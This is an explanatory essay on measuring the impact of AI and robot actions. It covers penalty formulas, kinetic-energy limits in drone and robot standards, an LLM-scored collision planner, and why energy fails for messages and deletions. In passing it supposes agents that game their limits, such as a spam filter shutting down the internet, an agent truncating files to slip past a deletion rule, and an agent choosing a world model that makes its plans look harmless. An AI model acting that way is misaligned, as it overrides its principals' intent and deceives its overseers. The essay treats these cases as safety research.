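# Measuring the Impact of an AI System's Actions

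## What does it mean to measure the impact of an action?

An impact measure is a rule that assigns a number to how much an action changes the world, compared with what would otherwise have happened. Most work on the idea comes from AI safety, where designers want a machine to finish its task without changing much else. Some actions already have a usable number. If a robot drives into a shelf, engineers can calculate the energy of the collision in joules, and more joules usually means more damage. There is no agreed equivalent for deleting a file, sending a message or placing a trade.

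The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. An *agent* is whatever chooses the actions, such as a robot, a trading program, or an assistant with access to someone's email. A *state* describes the world, or the part of it that matters for the model, at one moment. For a robot in a room with a vase, the state might record only where the robot stands and whether the vase is whole. An *action* takes the world from one state to the next, and chance sometimes affects which state comes next.

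The *null action* is the action that counts as doing nothing, and other actions are compared with it. In a toy simulation, the programmer defines it. Outside a simulation it is harder to define, as Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who works on side effects, said in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. For example, a robot that stops moving while it carries a heavy box may drop the box.

### Impact, side effect, harm and risk

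Suppose a robot has to cross a room. It takes the direct path and breaks a vase standing in the way.

The *impact* of crossing is everything that is different because the robot crossed. The robot is now on the far side, and the vase is broken. Impact includes good changes as well as bad ones, so if the robot had straightened a crooked picture on its way, that would count too.

Krakovna defines a *side effect* as an impact of an agent that is "unnecessary for achieving its objective". The robot's task was to reach its new position, so that change is not a side effect. The broken vase is a side effect because the robot could have gone around it.

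*Harm* is a change that leaves someone worse off, so identifying it requires knowing what is good for the people concerned. If the owner hated the vase, the robot caused a side effect but no harm. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which brought side effects to the attention of mainstream machine learning, treats avoiding them as a proxy for avoiding harm to other people, and accepts that a side effect everybody likes need not be avoided. An agent can also do harm without any side effect if its task is itself harmful, such as demolishing an occupied house.

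*Risk* concerns how likely bad outcomes are and how bad they would be. A robot that passes two centimetres from the vase without knocking it over has had no impact on the vase, but it risked breaking it. Amodei and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a cleaning robot creates a risk by bringing a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, even though it has so far only moved the bucket.

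### Why a designer would want the number

A designer who rewards the robot only for reaching the far side unintentionally gives everything else in the room no value. Amodei and colleagues point out that an agent optimising such a reward may cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage at the task. For example, the robot would break the vase if going through it saved half a second.

A designer could penalize the agent for breaking the vase, but would also have to anticipate every other kind of damage it could do in the room, such as shorting out the electrical sockets or denting the walls. The problem gets worse as the agent gets more capable. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) gives the example of a powerful system told to filter spam, which could achieve its goal by shutting down the entire internet. The designer could add "and don't kill anyone" to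 its instructions, then "and don't imprison people", then clauses about happiness and liberty, but the list keeps growing with the number of things the system can do.

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) gives an older, working example of such a list. It describes a software agent instructed to bring disk use below 90%, which succeeds by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody had backed up. The paper proposes `dont-disturb` rules, which override the agent's goals. Under a rule against deleting any file not yet copied to tape, the agent must either archive the file first or free the space another way, and it must refuse the request if it can do neither. This works for the case described, but read literally, the rule covers only whether the file exists. An agent able to cut a file down to zero bytes would free the same space without breaking the rule.

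In the low-impact approach, the designer specifies what the agent should achieve and tells it to change little else, in the hope that "change little" is easier to specify than "do no harm". One reason for this hope is that side effects are similar across tasks. A painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture, so a solution for one might carry over to the other. People have also already arranged much of the world to suit themselves, so a random disruption is more likely to hurt than to help. Naiff and Goel (2023) add in *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, that overstating an action's impact makes the agent less useful but does not make it dangerous.

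Measuring impact may be less simple than hoped, because it may be impossible to say which changes count as big without first saying what people value. Krakovna thinks a useful measure probably needs that information.

### The penalty formula

Armstrong and Levinstein write the general form as

U = u − μR

Here u measures how well the agent does its task, R is the impact measure, and μ is a positive number that sets how much u must increase to offset one unit of impact. The agent picks the plan with the highest U.

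To see how the parts interact, suppose the robot earns 10 points for reaching the far side and loses 1 for every second of travel. The direct path takes 4 seconds, so u = 6. The detour takes 6 seconds, so u = 4. Standing still earns 0. R counts 1 if the robot ends up somewhere else and 5 if the vase breaks.

| Plan | u | R | U at μ = 0.1 | U at μ = 1 | U at μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path, vase breaks | 6 | 6 | 5.4 | 0 | −24 |
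| Detour, vase intact | 4 | 1 | 3.9 | 3 | −1 |
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At μ = 0.1 the robot breaks the vase. At μ = 1 it goes around the vase, as it does for any μ between 0.4 and 4. At μ = 5 it does not move, because the penalty for even a harmless crossing is larger than the reward.

Naiff and Goel describe the natural way to find such a value, which is to start with μ so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent completes the task. They warn that there may be no safe and useful range between the values at which the agent does nothing and those at which it does damage. Even if there is one, the designers may not notice when they have left it, because the agent may foresee long-term effects that they do not.

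There may be no safe range for μ. Suppose the example stays the same, except that the measure counts only 0.1 for a broken vase. R is then 1.1 for the direct path and 1 for the detour. The detour beats the direct path only if μ exceeds 20, but the robot already prefers to stand still from about μ = 5.5. No value of μ makes it walk around the vase, because R gives too little weight to the damage the designer cares about.

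Armstrong and Levinstein add the condition that u should have an upper limit, which the agent should be able to get close to without much difficulty. R has no limit. Since standing still scores 0, the agent will never choose a plan with μR greater than the largest possible u. In the example u stays below 10, so at μ = 1 the robot will never choose a plan with R of 10 or more. If u were instead the number of paperclips produced, with no cap, then for any amount of impact, some number of paperclips would be large enough to outweigh it.

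### Budgets and review queues

Besides using R as a penalty, Amodei and colleagues suggest giving the agent a limited "budget" of impact, so that it does its task as well as it can while keeping R under some cap B. With B = 3, the robot takes the detour without anyone having to decide how many seconds a vase is worth. However, someone still has to choose the cap, and the agent has no reason to be careful while it is below it.

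People can also use the number to decide which actions to review. A person who supervises an agent cannot check every step of a long plan. If the agent sorts the steps by predicted impact, the person can start at the top and review as many as time allows. This use has the weakest requirements. A penalty needs R on a scale that trades off sensibly against reward, and a budget needs at least one meaningful threshold. A review queue needs only the right order, and even a crude measure might provide that, as long as it ranks catastrophic steps high enough to be reviewed.

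### Baseline, deviation and prediction

In Naiff and Goel's intuitive definition, an action has low impact if it made little difference compared with what would otherwise have happened. They split this into three problems, and every measure has to settle all three, even if its inventor doesn't mention them.

**The baseline** is the state or course of events with which we compare the world after the action. It could be the room as it was at the start, or the room as it would have become had the robot stood still. These differ when something else changes the room, such as people moving around in it, and the choice between them then affects what the robot has a reason to do. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) distinguishes this use of "baseline", which it attributes to the side-effects literature, from its own, in which a baseline is a standard of how well an agent ought to perform.

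**The deviation measure** is how far the actual state lies from the baseline. The worked example used a weighted count, with a weight of 1 for the robot's position and 5 for the vase. A plain count of changed facts would give R = 2 for the direct path and R = 1 for the detour, and the range of μ that saves the vase would shrink from 0.4–4 to 2–4. How the designer describes the state matters as much as the weights. In an example from Amodei and colleagues, a spinning fan changes constantly if the state includes the angle of its blades, but not if the state includes only that the fan is on.

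**The world model** predicts what an action will do. The agent has to score a plan before carrying it out, so R is always a forecast. Suppose two robots use the same baseline and deviation measure, with the original weights and μ = 0.5. The first correctly expects the vase to break, so it scores the direct path at 3 and the detour at 3.5, and takes the detour. The second wrongly gives the vase a 50% chance of surviving, so it expects an R of only 3.5 on the direct path, scores that path at 4.25, and takes it.

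Relying on forecasts has the advantage of excluding effects the agent could not have predicted. Almost any act has enormous consequences if one follows it far enough, because weather and much else amplify tiny disturbances. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who votes differently because of the apricots and so decides a close election. They do not want to call that breakfast high-impact, and a measure restricted to what the agent could predict beforehand would not count the election result. The drawback is that such a measure depends on the agent's own predictions. Naiff and Goel warn that the agent gains from adopting a model in which its plans look harmless, and they found little research on how to prevent this.

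### Three actions

A general measure of impact should return a number for each of the following, and ideally the three numbers should be comparable.

- **Action A.** A 50 kg warehouse robot moving at 1.5 m/s, a brisk walking pace, runs into something. The null action is to stay parked. The description leaves open what the robot hits, which could be an empty carton or somebody's ankle.
- **Action B.** A software agent deletes the only copy of a customer folder. The null action is to leave the folder alone. What the folder held is unknown, and so is whether anyone would have opened it again.
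- **Action C.** An agent sends an email that reads "Contract approved". The null action is to send nothing. The message is 17 characters long, and its effect depends on who reads it, whether they believe it, whether it is true, and what they were waiting to do once the approval came.

Action B closely resembles Weld and Etzioni's 1994 example of a disk-cleaning agent. B and C are also everyday concerns for companies that deploy AI agents. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, gives sending an email and deleting a file as examples of actions whose side effects may be difficult or impossible to reverse. It says the model should take extra care with such actions, but it does not assign a number to the impact of either.

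## How well does kinetic energy measure the impact of a collision?

Kinetic energy is the energy a body has because it is moving, and it equals half the body's mass times the square of its speed. For action A, the 50 kg robot moving at 1.5 m/s, that is ½ × 50 × 1.5², or about 56 joules (J). Aviation regulators use kinetic energy to decide which drones may fly near people, and robot engineers use it to work out how hard a machine may bump into a worker. It works well for comparing collisions that differ only in mass and speed, but less well when they also differ in what the robot strikes or how the robot strikes it.

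### Injury as a transfer of energy

Hugh De Haven, a research associate at Cornell's medical college, studied what happened to the body in accidents, while most early research looked for faults in the people who had them. In 1942 he published a mechanical analysis of how people had survived falls of 50 to 150 feet. The physician William Haddon, in *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* (1980), credits him with realising that the outcome depends on how much the body can tolerate and on the conditions of the impact, as well as on speed.

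James Gibson, a Cornell psychologist, claimed in 1961 that "injuries to a living organism can be produced only by some energy interchange." He listed five forms of energy that could cause injury: mechanical, thermal, radiant, chemical and electrical. Haddon reached essentially the same view three months later without reading Gibson's paper.

Both men had found what epidemiologists call an agent, the thing that must be present for a particular kind of damage to occur. In malaria, the agent is a parasite, and the mosquito only carries it. John Gordon, an earlier researcher, had already compared injuries with infectious diseases, but he named things like a loose floorboard as the agent. People can break bones without a loose floorboard, but not without mechanical energy.

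The theory needs some adjustment for certain cases. Drowning and carbon monoxide poisoning harm the body by interfering with its own energy exchange, and frostbite comes from a lack of heat. Haddon counted these as injuries too, and called a missing necessity such as heat a "negative agent".

The theory was immediately useful for collisions because it suggested measures other than improving people's behaviour. *Reducing Injuries and Their Results* (Baker and Haddon, 1974) recommends producing less energy (slower cars), changing how it reaches people (padded dashboards) and keeping people away from it (barriers). Travelwest's *Kinetic Energy Management, Haddon’s Matrix, and Road Safety* cites an estimate that US vehicle safety standards based on this approach saved 328,551 lives between 1960 and 2002.

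Gibson claims that energy is necessary for injury. This doesn't mean that more joules always cause a worse injury, and Baker and Haddon describe a counterexample. In tests published in 1955, a researcher named Stapp strapped himself in and slowed from 632 mph to a stop in 1.4 seconds, without permanent injury. If he weighed 75 kg, his body lost about 3 million joules, more than 50,000 times the energy of action A. He survived because his restraints held him properly and the stop took more than a second.

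### The energy available in a collision

A robot that hits an object does not always lose all its kinetic energy. If the object can move, the two may keep moving together, and the energy left in that shared motion does no damage during the collision.

To find how much is available for damage, take two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂, moving along the same line at speeds v₁ and v₂, and suppose that they stick together. Their total momentum stays the same, so their shared speed V satisfies

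(m₁ + m₂)V = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂

Subtracting the kinetic energy after the collision from the kinetic energy before it gives

E = ½ m_r (v₁ − v₂)², where m_r = m₁m₂ / (m₁ + m₂)

Here m_r is the *reduced mass*, which is always smaller than either of the two masses. E is the energy that goes into bending, crushing and heating the two bodies. If they bounce apart, some of E turns back into motion, so E is the most that their movement can contribute to lasting damage.

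A fixed wall behaves like a body of infinite mass, so the reduced mass is the robot's own 50 kg, and all 56 J are available. For a free-standing person of 75 kg, the reduced mass is 50 × 75 / 125 = 30 kg, and E is ½ × 30 × 1.5² ≈ 34 J. The other 22 J or so remain as kinetic energy, with the robot and person moving together at 0.6 m/s.

| What the robot hits | Mass that can move | Reduced mass | Energy available |
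|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wall | none | 50 kg | 56 J |
| Free-standing person | 75 kg | 30 kg | 34 J |
| Lower leg, swinging freely | 5 kg | 4.5 kg | 5 J |
| Empty carton | 0.5 kg | 0.5 kg | 0.6 J |

The table has a separate row for the leg because parts of the body can move separately. When a robot hits someone's shin, the shin moves first and the rest of the body follows later, if at all. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of safety limits for robot contact, notes that the body absorbs only part of the robot's energy, depending on the body's effective mass (how much of it moves in response) and how easily it gives way. Someone trapped between the robot and a wall cannot move away, so the figure goes back up to 56 J. According to the review, some earlier work limits the robot's total kinetic energy, which amounts to assuming this worst case every time. That assumption is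 sensible for a robot that can't detect what is behind the person.

The person's movement also matters, because the formula uses relative speed. If they walk towards the robot at 1.5 m/s, the relative speed doubles and the energy quadruples, to 135 J. If they walk away at that speed, the robot doesn't hit them.

A machine's mass and visible speed can also be misleading when it has moving parts inside. *Motor Physics*, a tutorial by an engineer at the robot maker 1X, compares mechanisms that each have 3 kg of spinning wheels and an arm that turns at the same speed. With a single wheel, stopping the arm dissipates 3 J. If half the mass is in a second wheel, connected through a gearbox and spinning ten times faster, stopping the arm dissipates about 150 J. At a gear ratio of 100, it dissipates 15,000 J. The arms would look the same on video. 1X sells robots with low gear ratios, so it has an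 interest in the comparison, but the arithmetic is right. The 56 J for action A counts only the robot's forward motion and would be too low if the spinning parts of its motors also had much kinetic energy.

The kinetic energy figure would also be too low if the robot kept driving after contact. A motor that pushes with 200 newtons (N) while the person's body gives way by 10 cm adds another 20 J.

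### Energy limits for drones

The current US rules, *Operations Over Human Beings* (eCFR, 2021), let operators fly small drones over people if the drone fits one of four categories. Any injury from a Category 2 drone must be less severe than the injury from a rigid object that transfers 11 foot-pounds (about 15 J) of kinetic energy. For Category 3, the threshold is 25 foot-pounds (about 34 J), and the operator must also stay away from open-air crowds. Category 1 has a weight limit of 0.55 pounds (250 g) instead of an energy threshold.

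These limits restrict how badly a drone can injure someone, although they are stated in joules. A drone carrying 60 J of kinetic energy could qualify for Category 3 if it crumpled on impact and so did less harm than a rigid object delivering 34 J. The manufacturer has to demonstrate this by test, analysis or inspection.

The same rules separately ban exposed rotors that would cut skin. The FAA (2021), the US aviation regulator, compared its reasoning with the road safety regulator's reasoning about cuts from car windows. Cuts to the face count as minor on the usual injury scale, but they can be disfiguring. A rotor blade can make such a cut with very little energy, so lowering the joule limit would have been a poor way to prevent it.

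The European limit is more than twice the upper US figure. Under EASA's *Annex to Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/945*, a class C1 drone that hits someone's head at terminal velocity must transmit less than 80 J to it. However, the EU limits the energy transmitted while the US limits the severity of the injury, so the two figures are not quite comparable.

A manufacturer can also skip the energy requirement by keeping the drone under 900 g. The class allows level flight at up to 19 m/s, and a drone just under 900 g has about 162 J of kinetic energy at that speed. Not all of that energy would reach the head, but the two ways to qualify are not equivalent. Weight is easier to check than transmitted energy, but the weight limit may allow a more dangerous drone than the energy limit would.

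The 80 J figure is also a threshold for registration. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019), operators should register if their drone could transfer more than 80 J to a person, or if flying it creates risks to privacy, personal data, security or the environment. The regulation does not express those other risks in joules.

### Force and pressure limits for robots

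Robots that work next to people without a fence have to meet more detailed limits. In 2016, a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, set the first limits for robot contact based on what the human body can tolerate, with separate values for 29 body regions. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) reports that the main standard for robot installations, ISO 10218-2:2025, now incorporates the specification. Power and force limiting, the method of making contact itself safe, is a formal requirement, while the table of body regions is in an annex as guidance.

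The standard distinguishes *transient* contact, in which the robot hits a body part that can recoil, from *quasi-static* contact, in which it clamps a body part that cannot move away. For both, it limits force and pressure, which is force divided by the area it acts on. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, explains that pressure limits matter most for sharp edges on tools and workpieces, and force limits for broad or padded surfaces.

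Energy still comes into the calculation. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes the basic method in the final draft of the standard, which takes half the robot's total mass as the mass behind the contact and works out the largest contact force from the kinetic energy. Converting one into the other requires knowing how stiff the body part is. If it behaves like a spring with stiffness k, then absorbing energy E produces a peak force of

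F = √(2Ek)

*ISO/TS 15066 Body Region Force and Pressure Limits*, a guide by the vendor Inmotion, gives stiffness values from 10 newtons per millimetre for the abdomen to 150 for the skull. At 34 J, the peak force is about 820 N using the abdomen value and about 3,200 N using the skull value. The skull figure is too high for a real collision, because a head weighs far less than a whole person and would move away before absorbing 34 J. But whenever the two body parts absorb the same energy, the skull experiences almost four times the peak force.

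The limits come from tests on volunteers. According to *ISO/TS 15066 Explained*, an industry article, the 2016 values are based on a University of Mainz study that tested 100 people on 29 areas of the body to find the point at which contact starts to hurt. Fraunhofer IFF (2021), a German research institute, ran more tests from 2015 to 2019. Its researchers struck over 100 people with a pendulum to imitate a moving robot, and pressed on them with an algometer, a device for measuring sensitivity to pressure, to imitate pinching. They used the results to calculate force and pressure limits for all 29 body parts, for both clamped and free contact.

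Researchers can test volunteers until they feel pain, but not until a bone breaks. A limit based on the onset of pain therefore protects people well but gives little information about how severe injuries become above it. An impact measure would also need that information to distinguish a bruise from a fracture. The thresholds could also be revised. *Collaborative Safety*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, lists a successor to ISO/TS 15066 on biomechanical thresholds and data, work on which began in June 2025.

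### Why joules are a good proxy

With kinetic energy, the three parts of an impact measure are fairly easy to specify for a collision. The baseline is a parked robot, which contributes no energy. The deviation is the energy available to do damage, in joules. The prediction requires only the robot's mass, its planned speed and a guess about what it will hit, all available before it moves.

Kinetic energy also has a unit, so two laboratories that measure the same collision should get the same answer. Calculating it doesn't require knowing what the people involved care about. Researchers have measured what tissue can tolerate, so a result can be compared with those measurements, whereas a penalty of 5 points for a broken vase has no similar measurement to check it against.

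This makes energy suitable for an impact budget. Suppose a designer uses the lower US drone figure, 15 J, as the cap for any collision between the warehouse robot and a person. With a reduced mass of 30 kg, the robot has to stay at or below 1.0 m/s near people. If the designer assumes that the person might be up against a shelf, the reduced mass rises to 50 kg and the top speed falls to about 0.77 m/s. The designer has to choose the cap, which depends on how much injury people will accept, but the speed limit can then be calculated from the cap and the reduced mass.

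Kinetic energy is harder to use as a penalty, because penalties add up over time and injuries often do not. A robot that nudges someone a hundred times at 0.34 J each may not leave a bruise, but a single 34 J collision could. The total energy is 34 J in both cases, so a penalty in joules is the same for both unless the designer adds a threshold below which a bump counts as zero.

Kinetic energy also doesn't account for how likely a collision is. It measures only something close to severity, whereas *A Cross-Domain Survey of Metrics for Modeling and Evaluating Collisions* (Marvel and Bostelman, 2014) considers metrics for both. If a robot simply multiplies energy by probability, a 1% chance of a 34 J collision with a person comes to 0.34 J. That is less than the 0.6 J for certainly bumping an empty carton, so the robot would choose the path that endangers the person.

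### Equal energy, different injury

Action A's 34 J against a person is almost exactly the upper US drone limit. Being hit by the robot could still be much better or much worse than being hit by a rigid object at that limit, depending on factors that kinetic energy doesn't measure.

**Contact area.** Suppose the robot's padded front panel pushes on someone with 820 N over an area of 20 by 20 cm. The pressure is about 2 N per square centimetre. If a bracket sticking out of the robot delivers the same force through one square centimetre, the pressure is 400 times higher. In its research on robot contact, the German accident insurers' association (DGUV, 2019) set out to test the hypothesis that people feel pain at a lower force when the contact area is smaller.

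**Duration.** Padding also makes the collision last longer, which lowers the peak force. Haddon's example is an astronaut, whose body gains and loses huge amounts of energy during a flight but does so slowly enough to avoid injury. Car-safety engineers use measures that take time into account, the best known being the head injury criterion (HIC). For a constant acceleration a, in multiples of gravity, that lasts T seconds, it is

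HIC = T × a^2.5

When the acceleration varies, engineers use its average over whichever short interval gives the highest score.

A 4.5 kg head moving at 5 m/s has 56 J of kinetic energy. If thick padding stops it evenly in 10 milliseconds, over 25 mm, the acceleration is about 51 times gravity and the head injury criterion (HIC) is about 185. If a thin layer stops it in 2.5 milliseconds, over 6 mm, the acceleration is about 204 times gravity and the HIC is about 1,480. US crash-test rules allow an HIC of up to 700 for a dummy the size of an average man, so only the impact with thick padding passes, even though the kinetic energy is the same in both cases.

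A thigh can tolerate a harder blow than an eye can, which is why the robot standard divides the body into regions and the EU drone rule specifies the head. A single joule limit for the whole body protects the weakest part only if it is set for that part.

Collisions with the same available energy can transfer different amounts of momentum. A 250 g steel ball flying at about 16.5 m/s would also have 34 J available in a collision with the same person. It would be far more likely than a padded robot to break a bone, but it would hardly move the person. The robot would shove them backwards at 0.6 m/s, which might knock them over, and a fall would release gravitational energy that the robot's kinetic energy doesn't include.

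Engineers can calculate or measure most of these factors. A designer who knows the robot's shape, the stiffness of its padding and the body part at risk can predict force, pressure or HIC instead of using kinetic energy. Each added factor improves the prediction but makes the measure less general, since a limit set for a padded panel hitting a thigh doesn't apply to a bracket hitting an eye.

### The object struck and what stands next to it

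A robot at work mostly bumps into objects, and no standard like ISO 10218-2 specifies what a wine glass can tolerate. Suppose that action A's robot hits a wine glass and then a toy bear, each free to move and weighing 200 g. The formula gives 0.22 J for both collisions, but most people would think hitting the glass matters more because it is more likely to break.

*IMPACT* (Ling, Owalekar and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner that tries to account for how well different objects tolerate contact. It is designed for a robot arm reaching into clutter, where there may be no path that avoids all contact. GPT-4o, a model that accepts images as well as text, receives a photograph of the scene and a list of the objects. It gives each object a whole number from 0 to 10, with higher numbers for objects that tolerate contact less well. In one scene, the wine glass got 8 and the toy bear 3.

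The planner then considers which way each low-cost object would move. It simulates many slightly different pushes and checks whether the object would end up against something else. This produces a safety score f between 0 and 1, which is lower when the push is likely to cause a bad collision. The planner combines it with the object's own cost M:

cost of contact = αM + (1 − α)(10 − 10f)

Here α sets how much the object counts compared with its surroundings. For a plastic bottle with M = 2 and α = 0.5, pushing it into open space (f = 0.9) gives a value of 1.5, while pushing it towards a wine glass (f = 0.1) gives 5.5. The robot, the bottle and the speed are the same in both cases. In *New AI Lets Robots Decide Which Collisions Are Safe*, USC's account of the work, Bovitz (2026) quotes Owalekar making the same point about a plastic bottle next to a glass one. The work has been accepted at ICRA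 2026, a major robotics conference.

Ling and colleagues tested the planner in 20 simulated scenes. It succeeded in 73.75% of trials, compared with 15.75% for the same search method when it had to avoid all contact. When they allowed contact but gave every object a penalty of 0, it succeeded in 65%. Most of the improvement therefore came from allowing contact, and judging the objects added about nine percentage points. A successful trial needed a low total penalty under GPT-4o's ratings, which favours a planner that minimises that penalty. Success also depended on a criterion independent of GPT-4o, which was that the robot must not move by 10 cm or more any of the one or two objects a human annotator had marked as unsafe.

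On a real arm, the planner succeeded in 61% of trials. An earlier system that follows instructions in everyday language about what it may touch succeeded in 49% with objects it had seen in training and 40% with new ones. In a separate study, 25 people watched pairs of videos and more often chose the paths planned with object costs. Some failures were mechanical, such as the arm getting stuck on the toy bear. Others happened because the object costs GPT-4o assigned did not match people's judgments.

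The planner's object costs are also incomplete, because they don't account for speed or force. Ling and colleagues note that if a measure penalises all collisions equally, one hard hit can score better than several gentle touches, even though people may prefer the touches. Kinetic energy would reflect how hard the hit was, but not whether it landed on the glass or the bear. A good measure for collisions needs both the energy and some knowledge of the object that receives it. The planner got that knowledge from a model trained on what people write and photograph.

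Even a measure with both parts would cover only damage from the contact itself. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research organisation for the safety of robots and other physical AI, argue that existing safety standards share this limitation. Their example is a robot that hands a knife to a toddler slowly and gently, which can involve less collision energy than nudging an empty carton.

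## Why does energy stop working as a measure when an action carries information?

Pressing the switch on an electric kettle takes perhaps 3 N of force over 5 mm, or 0.015 J of work. The kettle then draws 2,000 watts for three minutes and turns 360,000 J into heat, 24 million times what the finger supplied. The switch is a *trigger*, a device that lets a small input control the release of energy from another source. The energy an agent puts into a trigger may be almost unrelated to the energy released.

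A designer could count the energy released instead of the energy supplied. This is easy for a kettle, since the wiring fixes what the switch does, but it helps less when the surroundings vary. In a 2020 column in Communications of the ACM, the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson gave the example of a gun. Firing it away from oneself in an empty desert endangers nobody, but firing it in a crowded mall may kill a bystander, even though the pull on the trigger and the energy of the bullet are the same.

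A message is also a trigger, but its effect depends on who or what receives it. Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) describes the crash of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilot asked for clearance for the approach named after the Rozo radio beacon, then typed R into the flight computer. The approach chart identified Rozo by that letter, but the computer required the full name, ROZO, and used R for a beacon near Bogotá, so the plane turned towards the mountains.

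### Action C in joules

There is a physical minimum for the energy it takes to erase information. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit must release at least this much heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 K, the temperature of a warm room, the bound is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J per bit. In 8-bit text, the 17 characters of action C, "Contract approved", take up 136 bits, so erasing the message takes at least 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ J. The 56 J of action A is more than 10²⁰ times that minimum.

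"Contract rejected" and "Lunch is at noon." also have 17 characters each, so they get the same score. The first email may lead a supplier to start work, the second may lead it to cancel its orders, and the third probably does neither. The Cali case is worse because the bound ranks the two inputs in the wrong order. R takes 8 bits and ROZO takes 32, so the entry that sent the plane towards the mountains scores a quarter as much as the correct one.

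Real equipment uses far more energy than Landauer's bound, but counting its actual consumption doesn't help. A laptop that draws 20 watts and takes three seconds to send the email uses 60 J, slightly more than action A. If the laptop took six seconds, the same email would score 120 J.

### Properties that messages lack

Energy is a good proxy in collisions partly because it is conserved. Whatever energy one body loses, others gain as motion, damage or heat. The robot starts with 56 J, so it can't deliver more than 56 J in total unless its motor keeps pushing. But a person who sends an email doesn't lose the text. If ten people receive it, each has the whole text and can forward it. The energy in the cables is still conserved, but it doesn't limit what the readers do.

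Energy also tends to weaken with distance. At ten times the distance, the sound of an explosion in open air is about a hundredth as intense, so a safety officer can keep people outside a marked zone. A radio signal weakens too, but relays can restore it so that the text arrives complete. "Contract approved" has the same effect on the supplier's plans whether the supplier is in the next office or on another continent.

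Amounts of energy add up, even where injuries don't. Messages have no such rule:

- A second copy of "Contract approved" usually changes little.
- "Contract rejected", sent an hour later, may undo the first message, or it may arrive after the supplier has bought the steel.
- One email containing an account number and another containing its PIN may each be useless to a thief who has only one of them. With both, the thief can empty the account.

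A score for one message therefore depends on what other messages the receiver has had.

It is also harder to set tolerance limits for information than for physical contact. Contact limits for robots are possible because bodies respond to pressure in roughly similar ways, but readers' responses to a message vary much more. An archiving program only stores the message "Contract approved", while a purchasing manager might spend a million dollars because of it. The same manager may respond differently next month, after being deceived by a fake message.

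However, an organisation can create its own tolerance. If a clerk can pay out at most $5,000 without a second signature, an email that fools only the clerk can cost at most $5,000 per payment. This works much like a speed limit for the robot, but the limit comes from the company's rules, and nobody could work it out from the email.

Finally, the effect of a message depends on what the receiver already believes, whereas a skull breaks at about the same force regardless of the person's beliefs. Leveson's column explains that a controller, whether a pilot or a program, chooses actions using a model of the current situation, and that accidents from unsafe control actions most often happen because the model is wrong. A message acts by changing that model, and the size of the change depends on what the model was before.

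Suppose a supplier starts production once it is at least 80% sure that the customer has approved the contract. It thinks the email "Contract approved" is 19 times as likely to arrive if the customer has approved as if the customer has not. By Bayes' rule, the email multiplies the supplier's odds that the customer has approved by 19.

| Belief before the email | Belief after | Production before | Production after |
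|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | Not started | Not started |
| 50% | 95% | Not started | Started |
| 90% | 99% | Started | Still running |

The email is equally convincing in all three cases, but it changes the supplier's behavior only in the second. The largest change in belief, from 10% to 68%, has no effect on production.

Information theory takes expectations into account. An event with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of information, so less likely events carry more. To a reader who was 99% sure of approval, "Contract approved" carries about 0.014 bits and "Contract rejected" about 6.6. This improves on counting characters, which would give both messages the same score. But it measures only surprise, so the result of a fair coin toss carries one bit regardless of how much money is bet on it.

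When the receiver is a program, its response may be easier to predict. If a script ships goods whenever an email contains the exact words "Contract approved", an engineer can read the code and treat the message like the kettle's switch. The prediction still comes from the code and the contents of the warehouse, not from the number of bits in the email.

### Leveson's objection to energy models

According to Leveson, the most common accident models assume that an accident is an uncontrolled release of energy or an interference with its normal flow. She objects that people increasingly rely on information systems, where lost or incorrect information can lead to "unacceptable physical, scientific, or financial losses."

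She also argues that accidents can come from a failure of control even when nothing breaks. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. The spacecraft's landing legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded during descent, as the engineers knew they would. The onboard software treated these signals as a sign that the spacecraft had landed, as its specification required, and shut down the engines, so the lander crashed. Because the shutdown command stopped a release of energy, a measure that counted only the energy released by the command would score it zero.

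Omissions cause a similar problem because they have no energy to measure. The book also describes the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. The crew member who should have closed them was asleep in his cabin. The captain couldn't see the doors from the wheelhouse, had no indicator light for them, and assumed they were shut. Water flooded the car deck, the ship capsized, and 193 people died. Nobody had warned the captain, though a warning would have taken very little energy.

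*Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* (Leveson, 2004) instead explains an accident as the failure of a system of people, machines and rules to enforce its safety constraints, such as "the engines keep running until the lander has touched down". This often happens because the system has changed gradually. For action C, a constraint might be that nobody announces an approval before the legal department has signed. This constraint would distinguish a true email from a false one, which a measurement in joules can't do.

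However, this approach only identifies which constraint an action would break. It doesn't produce a number for comparing how bad different violations are. Somebody also has to write the constraints, which brings back the growing list of prohibitions that impact measures were supposed to avoid.

### Does hazardous energy still have to be released?

A defender of energy models can reply that information never hurts anybody by itself. The plane near Cali and the lander both had a great deal of kinetic energy, and the faulty information only directed the energy they already had. Leveson accepts much of this, writing in her Communications of the ACM column that "physical energy is usually required to inflict physical harm" and that software releases only bits. She concludes that engineers can't assess the safety of software without including the process it controls.

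A designer could treat a message as a trigger and count the energy it releases as part of its impact. This mostly works for physical harm, but it works much less well for losses that aren't physical.

A fraudster can pose as a supplier, email a company's accounts clerk new bank details, and get the clerk to pay a $200,000 invoice into the fraudster's account. The company loses $200,000, even though the banks' computers do the same work as they would for an honest payment and no hazardous energy is released.

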